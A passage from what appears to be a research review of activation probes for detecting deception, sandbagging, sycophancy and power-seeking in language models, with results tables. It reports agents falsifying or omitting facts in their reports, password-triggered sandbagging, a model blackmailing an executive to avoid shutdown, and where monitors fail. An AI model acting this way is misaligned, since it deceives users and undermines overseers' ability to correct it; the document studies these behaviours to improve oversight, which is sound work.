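Probes trained on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception performed worse on spontaneous deception. This difference was far larger when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while one trained on spontaneous examples identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

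The way the two sets are labelled may explain the asymmetry. In the instructed set, the instruction determines each reply's label, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous set, honest and deceptive replies both follow prompts with an incentive to deceive, so a probe can't use that shortcut. Luikham also suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, and that a probe forced to learn them generalises better.

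Luikham's measurements are consistent with a partial overlap between instructed and spontaneous deception. The cosine between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap on DolusChat, a dataset in which an AI assistant knows something sensitive and either reveals or misrepresents it. Its linear lie detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 on an 8B Llama model and 0.98 on a 70B one. Most of the deceptive test replies came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive. Only 271 of the 8B model's 2,979 deceptive replies and 122 of the 70B model's 2,928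 were produced without one. The detector flagged 9% of these spontaneous lies in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model.

A probe can fail on spontaneous lies and still have a high overall AUROC because there are so few of them. They make up 4.2% of the 70B model's deceptive replies. A probe that was perfect on instructed lies and at chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.979, almost exactly the reported figure.

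Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each deceptive reply with the truthful reply in the same scenario, so that differences between scenarios couldn't affect the result. The detector scored the deceptive reply higher in 90–100% of pairs when the model was instructed to deceive, but in only 53–72% when it deceived spontaneously, depending on the model and the detector's training data.

They defend the detector by arguing that the lies it missed are subtle. Many mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and several reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply does. In one scenario, an assistant knows that explosives disguised as religious artefacts have passed through its checkpoint. The reply labelled deceptive tells the religious leader this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector scores both at 0.09. In another, an assistant claims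 to be meeting 82% of its commitments to a refugee shelter but then admits that the last delivery was 40% short.

These examples weaken the result, since a detector shouldn't be expected to separate two replies that disclose the same thing. But they don't show that the detector is useful in practice. If spontaneous deception usually relies on framing and omission, a detector that works only on blatant lies will miss most of it. Nobody has yet relabelled these replies by hand to find out how many are clearly deceptive, and the 9% and 2% could rise considerably if only the clear cases counted.

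The subtlety may also explain why Luikham's transfer result was so much better. An AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception would be surprising if most of the deceptive replies were as ambiguous as the one about explosives.

### Role-play and fiction

Probes can also wrongly flag fiction as deception. A model that writes a villain's lies isn't deceiving anyone, but in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe with Apollo's instructions flagged many harmless replies that involved writing fiction. Its training pairs use the word "pretend" and contrast two characters, so it may have learned to detect playing a dishonest character as well as deceiving.

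von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on role-play of another sort. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then compared these answers with the same models' correct answers as ordinary assistants, 8,916 replies in all.

Most of the probes separated false answers from correct ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every correct one followed an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt came first. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers after the character prompt.

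| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Plain and negated facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Facts, with some wrong answers on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Apollo's main probe fell below chance with the flat-earther prompt, because it tended to give the correct answer about the Earth a higher deception score than the false one. The DolusChat probe's performance hardly changed, perhaps because the honest and deceptive replies in its training data share the same prompt. The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues retrained to remove the instruction-following confound. Its training data included no characters like the flat-earther, so its high score here is better evidence than its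 perfect score on the square brackets.

Whether a low score on this test counts as a failure depends on what the probe is for. Von Klinski and colleagues count the medieval physician's falsehoods as lies, because a user who reads false medical advice may come to harm whatever the model's reason for writing it. On that view, a probe should flag them. Someone who wants to detect attempts to mislead would consider the same flag a false alarm, at least when the user asked for the character, so a single probe can't serve both purposes.

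### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

In Apollo's scenarios, a reader of the transcript could usually see what the model was hiding. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench partly to include lies that a reader can't identify. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open models in seven settings. In one of the hardest settings, a user asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question about biology or computer security. The model has shown elsewhere that it does know, but it says no, and nothing in the reply distinguishes it from an honest "no".

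*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the settings with Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table shows the AUROC of a logistic regression probe trained on other data and of one trained on half the examples from the same setting. Both use a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Setting | What the lie is | Trained on other data | Trained on the same setting |
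|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | A false claim about itself, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harmful choice | Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column also used a follow-up question that asked the model whether its last reply was deceptive. The question alone doesn't explain the difference, because a probe with the same question but different training data scored only 0.12 on denied knowledge. The activations contain information that separates the classes, but probes trained on the usual data don't learn to detect it.

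Moustafa and colleagues read the very low scores as a sign that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary lies, but the wording of the replies could explain the scores more simply. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this setting are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that labels every denial a lie, without using activations, therefore has an AUROC of 0.916, and the opposite rule has an AUROC of 0.084. A probe that gives lower scores to sentences like "I do not know" would thus have an AUROC close to 0.1, regardless of what the model represents internally.

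The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt high scores. When Al Zami and colleagues trained an Apollo-style probe at Llama's middle layer, its AUROC on denied knowledge was 0.936, barely better than the rule about denials. At a shallower layer, the AUROC was 0.109. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the middle-layer probe flagged none of the 139 lies. It scored most of them above the honest replies in the same setting, but all of them below the top 1% of ordinary replies.

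A fairer test compares lies and honest replies that have the same wording. Llama replied "I do not know the answer." 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly, and the Apollo-style probe scored 0.779 on these replies. That isn't far above what random directions can achieve, since the best 2.5% of them scored at least 0.733. Many directions separate the lies from the honest replies to some degree because the two groups answer different questions.

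Al Zami and colleagues also tried to detect the knowledge directly. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places, and followed each with the same denial as the model's reply. They used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a "knowledge direction", which required no labelled lies. It scored 0.793 on Llama's identical denials and 0.840 on Mistral's, both above the range for random directions. It scored just above that range on Qwen's and within it on Gemma's, though Gemma produced only 34 lies.

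The direction may partly detect the kind of question, since a text classifier could tell the two groups of questions apart 95% of the time. Even so, the approach is promising for this kind of lie because it looks for the one thing that makes the denial false, but it is not yet a usable monitor. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, all six detectors missed more than half of the lies on every model.

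### What agents leave out

An agent that works with tools can mislead its user about what it has done, and the record of its actions often shows this. *AgentDecept* contains 477 simulated office and household tasks that put agents under some pressure, such as a conflicting order or a corrupted file. A language model then compares each agent's report with what its tools returned, and looks for three types of deception:

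- Falsification is an explicit false claim. One agent ran out of queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone.
- Concealment leaves out a fact that the report should have included. Another agent added songs to a playlist, gave up on removing others and reported only the additions.
- Equivocation plays down a known problem or steers attention away from it.

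At two strict thresholds, the falsification probe caught 7 of 37 runs (18.9%) and 21 of 37 runs (56.8%). Both rates are quite uncertain because there were so few runs. A 95% confidence interval for the first is about 9% to 34%. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught all 37 runs.

The researchers also combined three probes, one for each type of deception, into a single alarm. It caught 17.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate and 35.9% at 2%. We can't learn much about concealment or equivocation from these results, because 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in the test contained falsification. The imbalance arose partly because falsification was the most common type for most of the agents. But concealment made up 24% of the classified cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nobody knows how many of those a probe would catch.

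Operators would also see false alarms in a larger share of runs than the false positive rates suggest, because the rates apply to each neutral turn and a run lasts 16 turns on average. If alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would give a false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length.

The researchers also ran transcripts from Google's Gemini through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. GLM's activations can reflect a contradiction between the report and the tool output, but they can't contain Gemini's intention to mislead. This setup suits falsification, which leaves evidence in the transcript. It could also work for some concealment, because the omitted fact usually appears earlier in the run. It could not detect a lie like Llama's false "I do not know the answer", where the evidence exists only inside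 the model that wrote the reply.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is especially hard to detect because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an ordinary one. Apollo's probe detected it well in the 70B Llama model, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on every test set. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a probe with the same instructions as Apollo's on sandbagging in Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 0.518. The best alternative, which used instructions about concealment, scored 0.657.

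*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial test. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A second team, which wasn't told which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to find them using prompts, transcripts and deception probes much like Apollo's.

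The probes worked on one sandbagger, which the researchers called Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tasks and fell when the researchers supplied the password, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct. One exception was noughts and crosses, where Cedar's scores tended to be higher when it played well than when it blundered.

The probes failed on the other sandbagger, Oak. Oak underperformed on only one task, a set of hacking challenges, and its probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. Oak and a harmless model called Baobab also set off the probes by using double negatives and repeating multiple-choice options. The second team could see that these habits caused the high scores, but had no clean way to correct for them. They didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and in this phase classified only one of the five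 models correctly.

After the game, the researchers tried a probe trained specifically on sandbagging, but it did no better. It gave Cedar higher scores on two tasks but not on a third where Cedar was also sandbagging, and it missed Oak entirely. It too was trained on instructed behaviour, using examples from a smaller model that had been told to underperform.

Oak's case may not be a missed deception. The first team had trained the models directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model may have learned to underperform by reflex, without representing itself as doing so on purpose. If so, there was no deceptive state for a probe to find. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the tests.

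### Several things, or poor samples of one?

These results could mean that "deception" covers several different things inside a model, in which case researchers need a specialised probe for each. They could also mean that deception is mainly or entirely one thing and that researchers have trained their probes on poor samples of it, in which case they need better training data.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, probes trained on part of a dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten, but probes scored low on new datasets. Two explanations fit both results. Each dataset may have its own kind of deception, or they may all have the same kind, along with confounds peculiar to each dataset that a probe could exploit.

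Some of the evidence that different kinds of lie don't all share one signal comes from changing the lies in a probe's training data. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes with added examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or all three. The best choice depended on the setting and the layer, and the mixture was never the best. If all lies shared one signal, the mixture should have helped the probe find it. But every version had 1,000 added examples, so the mixture had only about a third as many of each type, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

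Other evidence suggests that probes miss some deception because their training samples are poor. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on one of six Llama datasets at a time and tested them on the other five, and the average AUROC was 0.732. It rose to 0.850 when they trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth, and to 0.915 with denied knowledge left out. Luikham's probes for spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception. Von Klinski and colleagues' best probe on all 15 of their characters taken together had trained on none of them. It was made by adding only one kind of example, wrong answers given on instruction, to the training data.

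The 16 types of deception may also be less distinct than their names suggest. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave scores that correlated at 0.84 or more with one another. Only the counterfeiting probe gave scores that didn't correlate closely with any other probe's. The 16 descriptions therefore produced fewer than 16 different detectors. This can't show that the model has only one kind of deception, since all the probes were trained on the same sort of reply.

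The poor-samples reading seems stronger for explicit false statements, where correcting a known fault in the data has repeatedly improved transfer. It works less well for denied knowledge and omission, where the reply is deceptive because of something the model knows but doesn't mention. Al Zami and colleagues made progress on these cases by looking for that knowledge instead of the lie. Both readings could also be partly right, with some directions shared by many kinds of falsehood and others specific to a few, an idea known as the truthfulness spectrum. In that case, better samples of false statements would help probes catch the Boeing spokesperson, but would do little to help them catch an agent that truthfully lists the songs it added and leaves out the ones it failed to remove.

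## Does a sycophancy probe detect deference to the user, or only agreement?

A model that answers "5" when asked for 18 − 12 is wrong, but it has deferred to the user only if the user suggested 5. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, lay out the possibilities in a grid, shown here for a model that knows the answer is 6:

| | The model replies "6" | The model replies "5" |
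|---|---|---|
| The user claimed the same number | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The user claimed the other number | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A probe that detects only agreement would flag the model for agreeing with a user who is right as well as for deferring to one who is wrong. If users are right nine times out of ten and the model always agrees with them, nine in ten of the probe's flags will be false alarms.

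### Separating two kinds of agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues used nine datasets of sums and simple factual statements. They varied whether the user's claim was true, whether the reply agreed with it, and whether the reply praised the user, as in "You are brilliant."

A model that doesn't know the answer can repeat a false claim out of ignorance, so questions were kept only if they passed two tests. When asked neutrally, the model had to assign the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one. It also had to give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

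For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from the activations at the end of the reply. In the main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions detected the two kinds of agreement with AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.8 between layers 5 and 15, and above 0.97 between layers 20 and 30. Praise was easy to detect by layer 8.

The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement also diverged across layers. Between layers 2 and 10, they were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, so they were nearly perpendicular, though it rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

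These AUROCs compare each behaviour with all the other examples, including disagreements, which are easy to tell apart from agreements. In a more direct test on Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers sorted replies into sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and disagreement. In early layers, the method recognised 19,958 of 20,000 disagreements but classified only 53% of the agreements correctly, where guessing between the two kinds would give 50%. In late layers, it classified 93% of the agreements correctly, which a probe that detected only agreement couldn't do.

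The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it writes and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Without steering, the model agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so the researchers steered away from genuine agreement and towards sycophantic agreement and praise. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

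| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering was less effective on harder material. In one test, which used questions that invite common misconceptions and did not apply the knowledge filter, the unsteered model endorsed the user's false claim 49.8% of the time. Strong steering along the sycophancy direction lowered this only to 45.3% or raised it to 52.7%, though it changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 points. In conversations where the user pressed a false belief over several turns, steering along the sycophancy direction made the model give in 0.26 turns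 earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how many times the model changed its position, increasing the number by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

### A direction that captured agreement in general

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a much less selective result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The study covers 25 topics, each with two opposing claims, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs" and its reverse, or "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round." Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed. A model that agrees with both claims is probably deferring to the user. Llama agreed with each side more than 60% of the time on seven topics, six of which were matters of taste or opinion.

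Buchan computed the direction at layer 8 of 32 by subtracting the average activation before "agree" replies from the average before "disagree" replies. Steering along it cut agreement on the seven sycophantic topics from 93% to about 10%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by about a fifth.

How much correct agreement the model lost depended on the prompt. Buchan repeated the test at half the strength on three topics of each kind, using the same direction with three framings:

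| Framing | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% → 41.1% | 100% → 96.6% |
| Neutral | 5.0% → 0.0% | 100% → 70.0% |
| Expert giving an honest assessment | 1.7% → 1.7% | 100% → 93.3% |

Each figure for true statements comes from about 30 replies on three facts, so the difference between 96.6% and 93.3% means little. The neutral row is more worrying, because steering reduced correct agreement by 30 points even though there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Someone who tested only the casual framing and the sycophantic topics would have concluded that the method worked.

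The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their directions come from different comparisons. Buchan's "agree" examples mixed both kinds of agreement, so averaging them captured what the two kinds share, which is agreement itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled the two kinds separately, so they could look for a difference between them.

Depth may matter too, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement have nearly the same direction in early layers. But Buchan also saw the unselective effect at layer 16, halfway through the model, so the choice of comparison is probably the main reason. The studies also differ in what they call sycophancy, which is mostly going along with the user's tastes in one and repeating a false claim in the other. The obvious next experiment is to steer on Buchan's topics using a direction built with Vennemeyer and colleagues'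 method.

Buchan did find signs that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. Activations before sycophantic and factual agreements varied along largely different directions, with much less overlap than between random splits of the same data. However, the sycophantic examples were about topics like pets and hot drinks, and the factual ones were about topics like vaccines and the Moon landing, which could explain much of the difference in activations.

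The fact that a direction steers a model effectively is weak evidence that it is specific to deference. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three directions for making a model abandon its answer when challenged. The most effective came from replies with added phrases such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree". It may well be a direction for agreement in general, and testing it on cases where the user is right would show whether it is.

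### The genuine-agreement control

The simplest way to test whether a probe detects more than agreement is to score it only on replies that agree with the user, some sycophantic and some genuine, with the same topics and reply format in both groups. A probe that detects only agreement will have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these replies, however well it did on the full dataset.

Bajwa and Poesio, who reused Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, did not run this control, but a minimum for its result can be calculated from their published figures. An overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each kind of negative, weighted by how common each kind is, and the AUROC against disagreements can't exceed 1. If 29% of the negatives in the test set are genuine agreements and 71% are disagreements, as in training, the best overall score on familiar topics, 0.976, implies an AUROC against genuine agreements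 of at least (0.976 − 0.71) / 0.29, or about 0.92. For arithmetic, where the best overall score is 0.879, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.58.

At a strict threshold, where a probe flags 1% of all negatives, it can flag at most 3.4% of the genuine agreements, even if every false alarm is one of them. The best probe caught 20% of the sycophantic replies at that threshold. A probe that responded only to agreement would flag both kinds of reply at the same rate, so this one was also detecting something else. No one has yet run the control that would measure how well it separates the two on new topics.

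*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) controls for agreement in its dataset of 1.4 million examples. The two examples in each pair have the same agreeing reply, such as "Yes, that's right", and differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so a probe cannot distinguish them by agreement or by the wording of the reply.

This design allows a different shortcut. Because the assistant always agrees, a probe could do well on these data by detecting only whether the user is mistaken, regardless of the reply. It would then flag a model that politely corrected its user. A full test therefore also needs cases where the assistant disagrees, scored separately.

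Wu and Wei's test of whether the model has learned a fact is also much looser than Vennemeyer and colleagues'. They kept a fact if a half-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to the true version and "no" to the false one. Only about one pair in eight passed, whereas coin-flip answers would pass one in four. Some of their "sycophantic" examples may therefore involve facts the model had never learned.

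### Agreement plus falsehood

A probe that passes the genuine-agreement control may still not detect deference. Of the agreements in the grid, only the sycophantic ones are false, so a probe can separate them from the genuine ones by detecting falsehood.

A probe could separate sycophantic agreement from the other three kinds of reply without detecting deference to the user, by adding a feature for agreement to a feature for falsehood. If a reply gets one point for agreeing with the user and one for being false, sycophantic agreement scores 2, genuine agreement and incorrect disagreement score 1, and correct disagreement scores 0. Every sycophantic agreement then ranks above every other reply, which gives an AUROC of 1.

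The same two features could produce the change in the cosine. Suppose that the four cells are equally large, that agreement shifts the activations by an amount A along one axis, and that falsehood shifts them by F along a perpendicular axis. Subtracting the average of the other three cells gives a sycophancy direction of (2A/3, 2F/3) and a genuine-agreement direction of (2A/3, −2F/3). Then

cosine = (A² − F²) / (A² + F²)

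In early layers, before the model has computed whether the reply is true, F is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. When F reaches 0.93 times A, the cosine is 0.07.

The selective effect of steering is also consistent with this explanation. Moving along the sycophancy direction pushes the model towards agreeing and towards being wrong. If the user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, both pushes favour "5". If the user correctly claims 6, the push towards agreeing favours "6" and the push towards being wrong favours "5". These can cancel out, which would leave genuine agreement unchanged.

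The results so far can be explained without a separate representation of sycophancy, but they don't rule one out. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. Comparing probe scores across the four cells is one way to check. If a probe merely adds the two features, making a reply false should raise its score by the same amount whether or not the reply agrees with the user. A much larger rise for agreements would suggest that the probe responds to the combination.

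Another limitation is that the replies came from templates, and the unsteered model almost never gave the sycophantic ones itself. The probes therefore measure how a model processes a sycophantic reply written for it, which may differ from what happens when the model itself defers to the user.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model gave way to the user. When the user challenged a correct answer with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", Gemma-3-4B switched to a wrong answer 41% of the time. A probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing these cases from those where the model kept its answer. The probe's direction overlapped only partly with known directions for truthfulness, which is some evidence that it detects more than falsehood. But in the paper's example, only the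 sycophantic reply opens with an apology, so the wording alone might be enough to tell the replies apart.

A probe that reads the activations before the model replies can't rely on the wording of the reply. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested this approach on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A direction in the activations seemed to predict which answers the model would abandon, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 on the examples used to calculate it. On held-out questions, the best AUROCs were only 0.58 and 0.55. The same method detected whether the user had pushed back with an AUROC of 1.000, so it could find a strong signal when there was one. In larger models, the activations may predict more clearly whether the model will give in.

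A probe might detect deference better if it targeted the user's influence on the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a small set of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, that carry the user's stated answer forward. They do this several layers before the model retrieves its own answer. Disabling these heads removed much of the sycophancy while reducing accuracy only slightly. However, the researchers kept only questions on which the model deferred to the user. A model that is given the user's opinion and rejects it might carry the same signal, in which case a probe on these heads would detect pressure from the user rather than deference.

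### Praise and social sycophancy

Unlike agreement, praise can't be checked against a fact. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted all the praise in their data as sycophantic, reasoning that a problem like 18 − 12 doesn't justify calling a mathematics professor brilliant. They included near misses such as "You are not exceptional" and "That's a passable question", so the probe had to do more than spot a remark about the user. But the data contain no deserved praise to serve as a comparison, as genuine agreement does for the agreement probe. The results therefore show that their direction detects praise, but not that it distinguishes excessive praise from deserved praise.

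A follow-up by the same group tries to define the excess. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, score it as

excess = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

How much praise is warranted depends on the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of them. Better work warrants more praise, but the same work warrants less if it comes from someone expected to be more able. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who solves a sum but is too much for an engineer who solves the same one.

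People don't fully agree on when praise is excessive. Two of the researchers judged this with a Cohen's kappa of 0.742, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experienced schoolteachers, who received only a definition of praise, had a kappa of 0.581 with each other and an average of 0.454 with the researchers. The automatic score had an AUROC of 0.919 against the researchers' labels and 0.843 against the teachers', so its measured accuracy depends partly on who did the labelling.

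A praise probe's AUROC would likewise measure how well it reproduces the judgement of particular people. A high score would not show that the probe had found the correct boundary between warranted and excessive praise. This matters most where excessive praise is most common. The researchers judged praise excessive in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning, but in no more than 2.8% on school mathematics, chemistry or economics.

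Social sycophancy raises the same difficulty. It includes validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct criticism and accepting a doubtful way of framing a problem. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can do all this without changing its judgement, and that whether it is undesirable depends on the context. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses psychometrics, the methods psychologists use to build and validate questionnaires, and bases its initial items partly on dictionary definitions. A good scale can make ratings more consistent, which would give a probe steadier labels, but those labels would still depend on raters' judgements.

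Some comparisons rely less on raters. Buchan's paired claims do this for opinions, since a model that tells one user that cats make better pets and another that dogs do can't be reporting a settled view. But this method can still mislead. On whether zoos are ethical, the model agreed with both sides most of the time, yet steering changed its answers far less than on other such topics, perhaps because it had a view of its own.

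A researcher could test this with praise by giving a probe two conversations that contain the same compliment on the same correct sum, one addressed to a child and the other to an engineer. A probe that detects only praise would score about 0.5, or chance, on these pairs. Someone would still have to decide how much praise each user deserves, but the test would show whether the probe's score depends on the user at all.

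## Can probes detect power-seeking, or only the situations that invite it?

A probe for power-seeking would have to distinguish an agent that takes administrator rights because its task needs them from one that takes them for later use. Researchers have hardly begun to test whether any probe can do this. In 2023, *Coup probes* proposed training a probe to flag a model attempting something catastrophic, such as a takeover. But Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, still listed power-seeking as future work.

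The closest result on held-out data is for self-preservation, one part of power-seeking. Zhou and colleagues' probes detected it with an AUROC of 0.956, but the test scenarios were generated and resembled the probes' training data. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for detecting when a model acquires resources or permissions.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes can detect a related behaviour, an agent working on a hidden side task. In 14 scenarios, an agent with tools had an ordinary main task, and in one condition it also had an instruction to do something the user didn't ask for. After each tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and probed the activations. Another language model labelled each action as serving the main task or the side task. Detection improved as the probes' training set grew.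 However, these agents were following an instruction, so the results may not carry over to an agent that oversteps its task unprompted, just as probes for instructed deception often miss spontaneous deception.

### A direction for power-seeking

In October 2025, an independent researcher computed a direction for power-seeking itself. The researcher first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model from Alibaba, on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character in a workplace. A filter removed openly malicious examples, and the training changed only layers 41 and 53 of the model's 64. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers about subjects such as budgets, gaming guilds and AI oversight on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 54 for covert power-seeking and 46 for overt misalignment.

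To find the direction, the researcher asked the original and fine-tuned models the same questions about organisational planning and averaged each model's activations over its own replies. The direction at each of the two layers was the fine-tuned model's average minus the original's.

The researcher then steered the original model along this direction. At a strength of 1, little changed. The model talked about education, healthcare and the climate when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. At a strength of 3, its power-seeking scores rose sharply. At 5, its answers often began with fairness and public welfare and then turned to manipulation. In one answer, the model told the user that true power lies with the people, and then that controlling public opinion would help the user keep a "grip on power".

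The researcher didn't test detection by using the direction to score labelled examples, and left that for later work. The direction may not detect power-seeking well, because the subtraction captures everything that differs between the two models' replies, including tone and vocabulary. The replies are also advice and plans, so the model doesn't acquire anything in them. A proper test would use replies from a single model, some power-seeking and some merely ambitious, on subjects other than organisational planning.

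### Too few examples

One obstacle is that models rarely seek power unprompted. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven leading models administer a Linux computer. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Ordinary methods were adequate for every task, but going further could be useful to the agent. For example, an agent asked to create a user account that can only read log files might also give itself unrestricted access to the machine.

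A language model flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks (1.82%), and human reviewers confirmed 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for about 24 of the 51 flags. Azarm and colleagues think some of its flagged behaviour was hallucination. Gemini had access to the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on the next one before it was instructed to. A probe trained on such cases might learn to detect confusion rather than power-seeking.

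Forty cases are too few to train and test a probe. If a researcher set aside 20 of them for testing and the probe caught 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 27% to 73%. Collecting 500 cases would take about 35,000 tasks at the confirmed rate of 1.43%. The seven models are also proprietary, so outside researchers can't read their activations.

Task difficulty is another confound. The rate of flagged power-seeking was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% in tasks that took five or fewer. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting that an agent has been struggling for a long time. The pattern also held among runs of the same task, so comparing only those runs wouldn't remove the confound.

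Researchers can easily get more examples of power-seeking by instructing a model to seek power. When Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and persist despite termination signals, their judge flagged all 40 runs. But a probe trained on those runs could learn to detect the instruction instead of the power-seeking.

Researchers can also build situations that push a model towards self-preservation. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* uses a well-known scenario in which an AI assistant at a company learns from emails that an executive is about to shut it down. Google's Gemma 3 12B used blackmail in 28% of runs. Adding three lines to the system prompt, which encouraged the model to use personal information to achieve its goals, raised this to 61%. The added lines give researchers about twice as many positive examples, but much of the behaviour is then due to the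 prompt.

It is also unclear what such behaviour reveals about a model's aims. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a study of shutdown scenarios in which each of 16 models could keep pursuing its goal only by taking a harmful action. The models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than protecting themselves. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a similar point about a simpler test, in that a small model's choice of "KEEP" over "STOP" doesn't show that it aims to survive.

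### Predicting an action before it happens

Ideally, a monitor would flag a harmful action before the agent takes it, and an early attempt at this looked very successful. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models trained to behave harmfully when a cue appears. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

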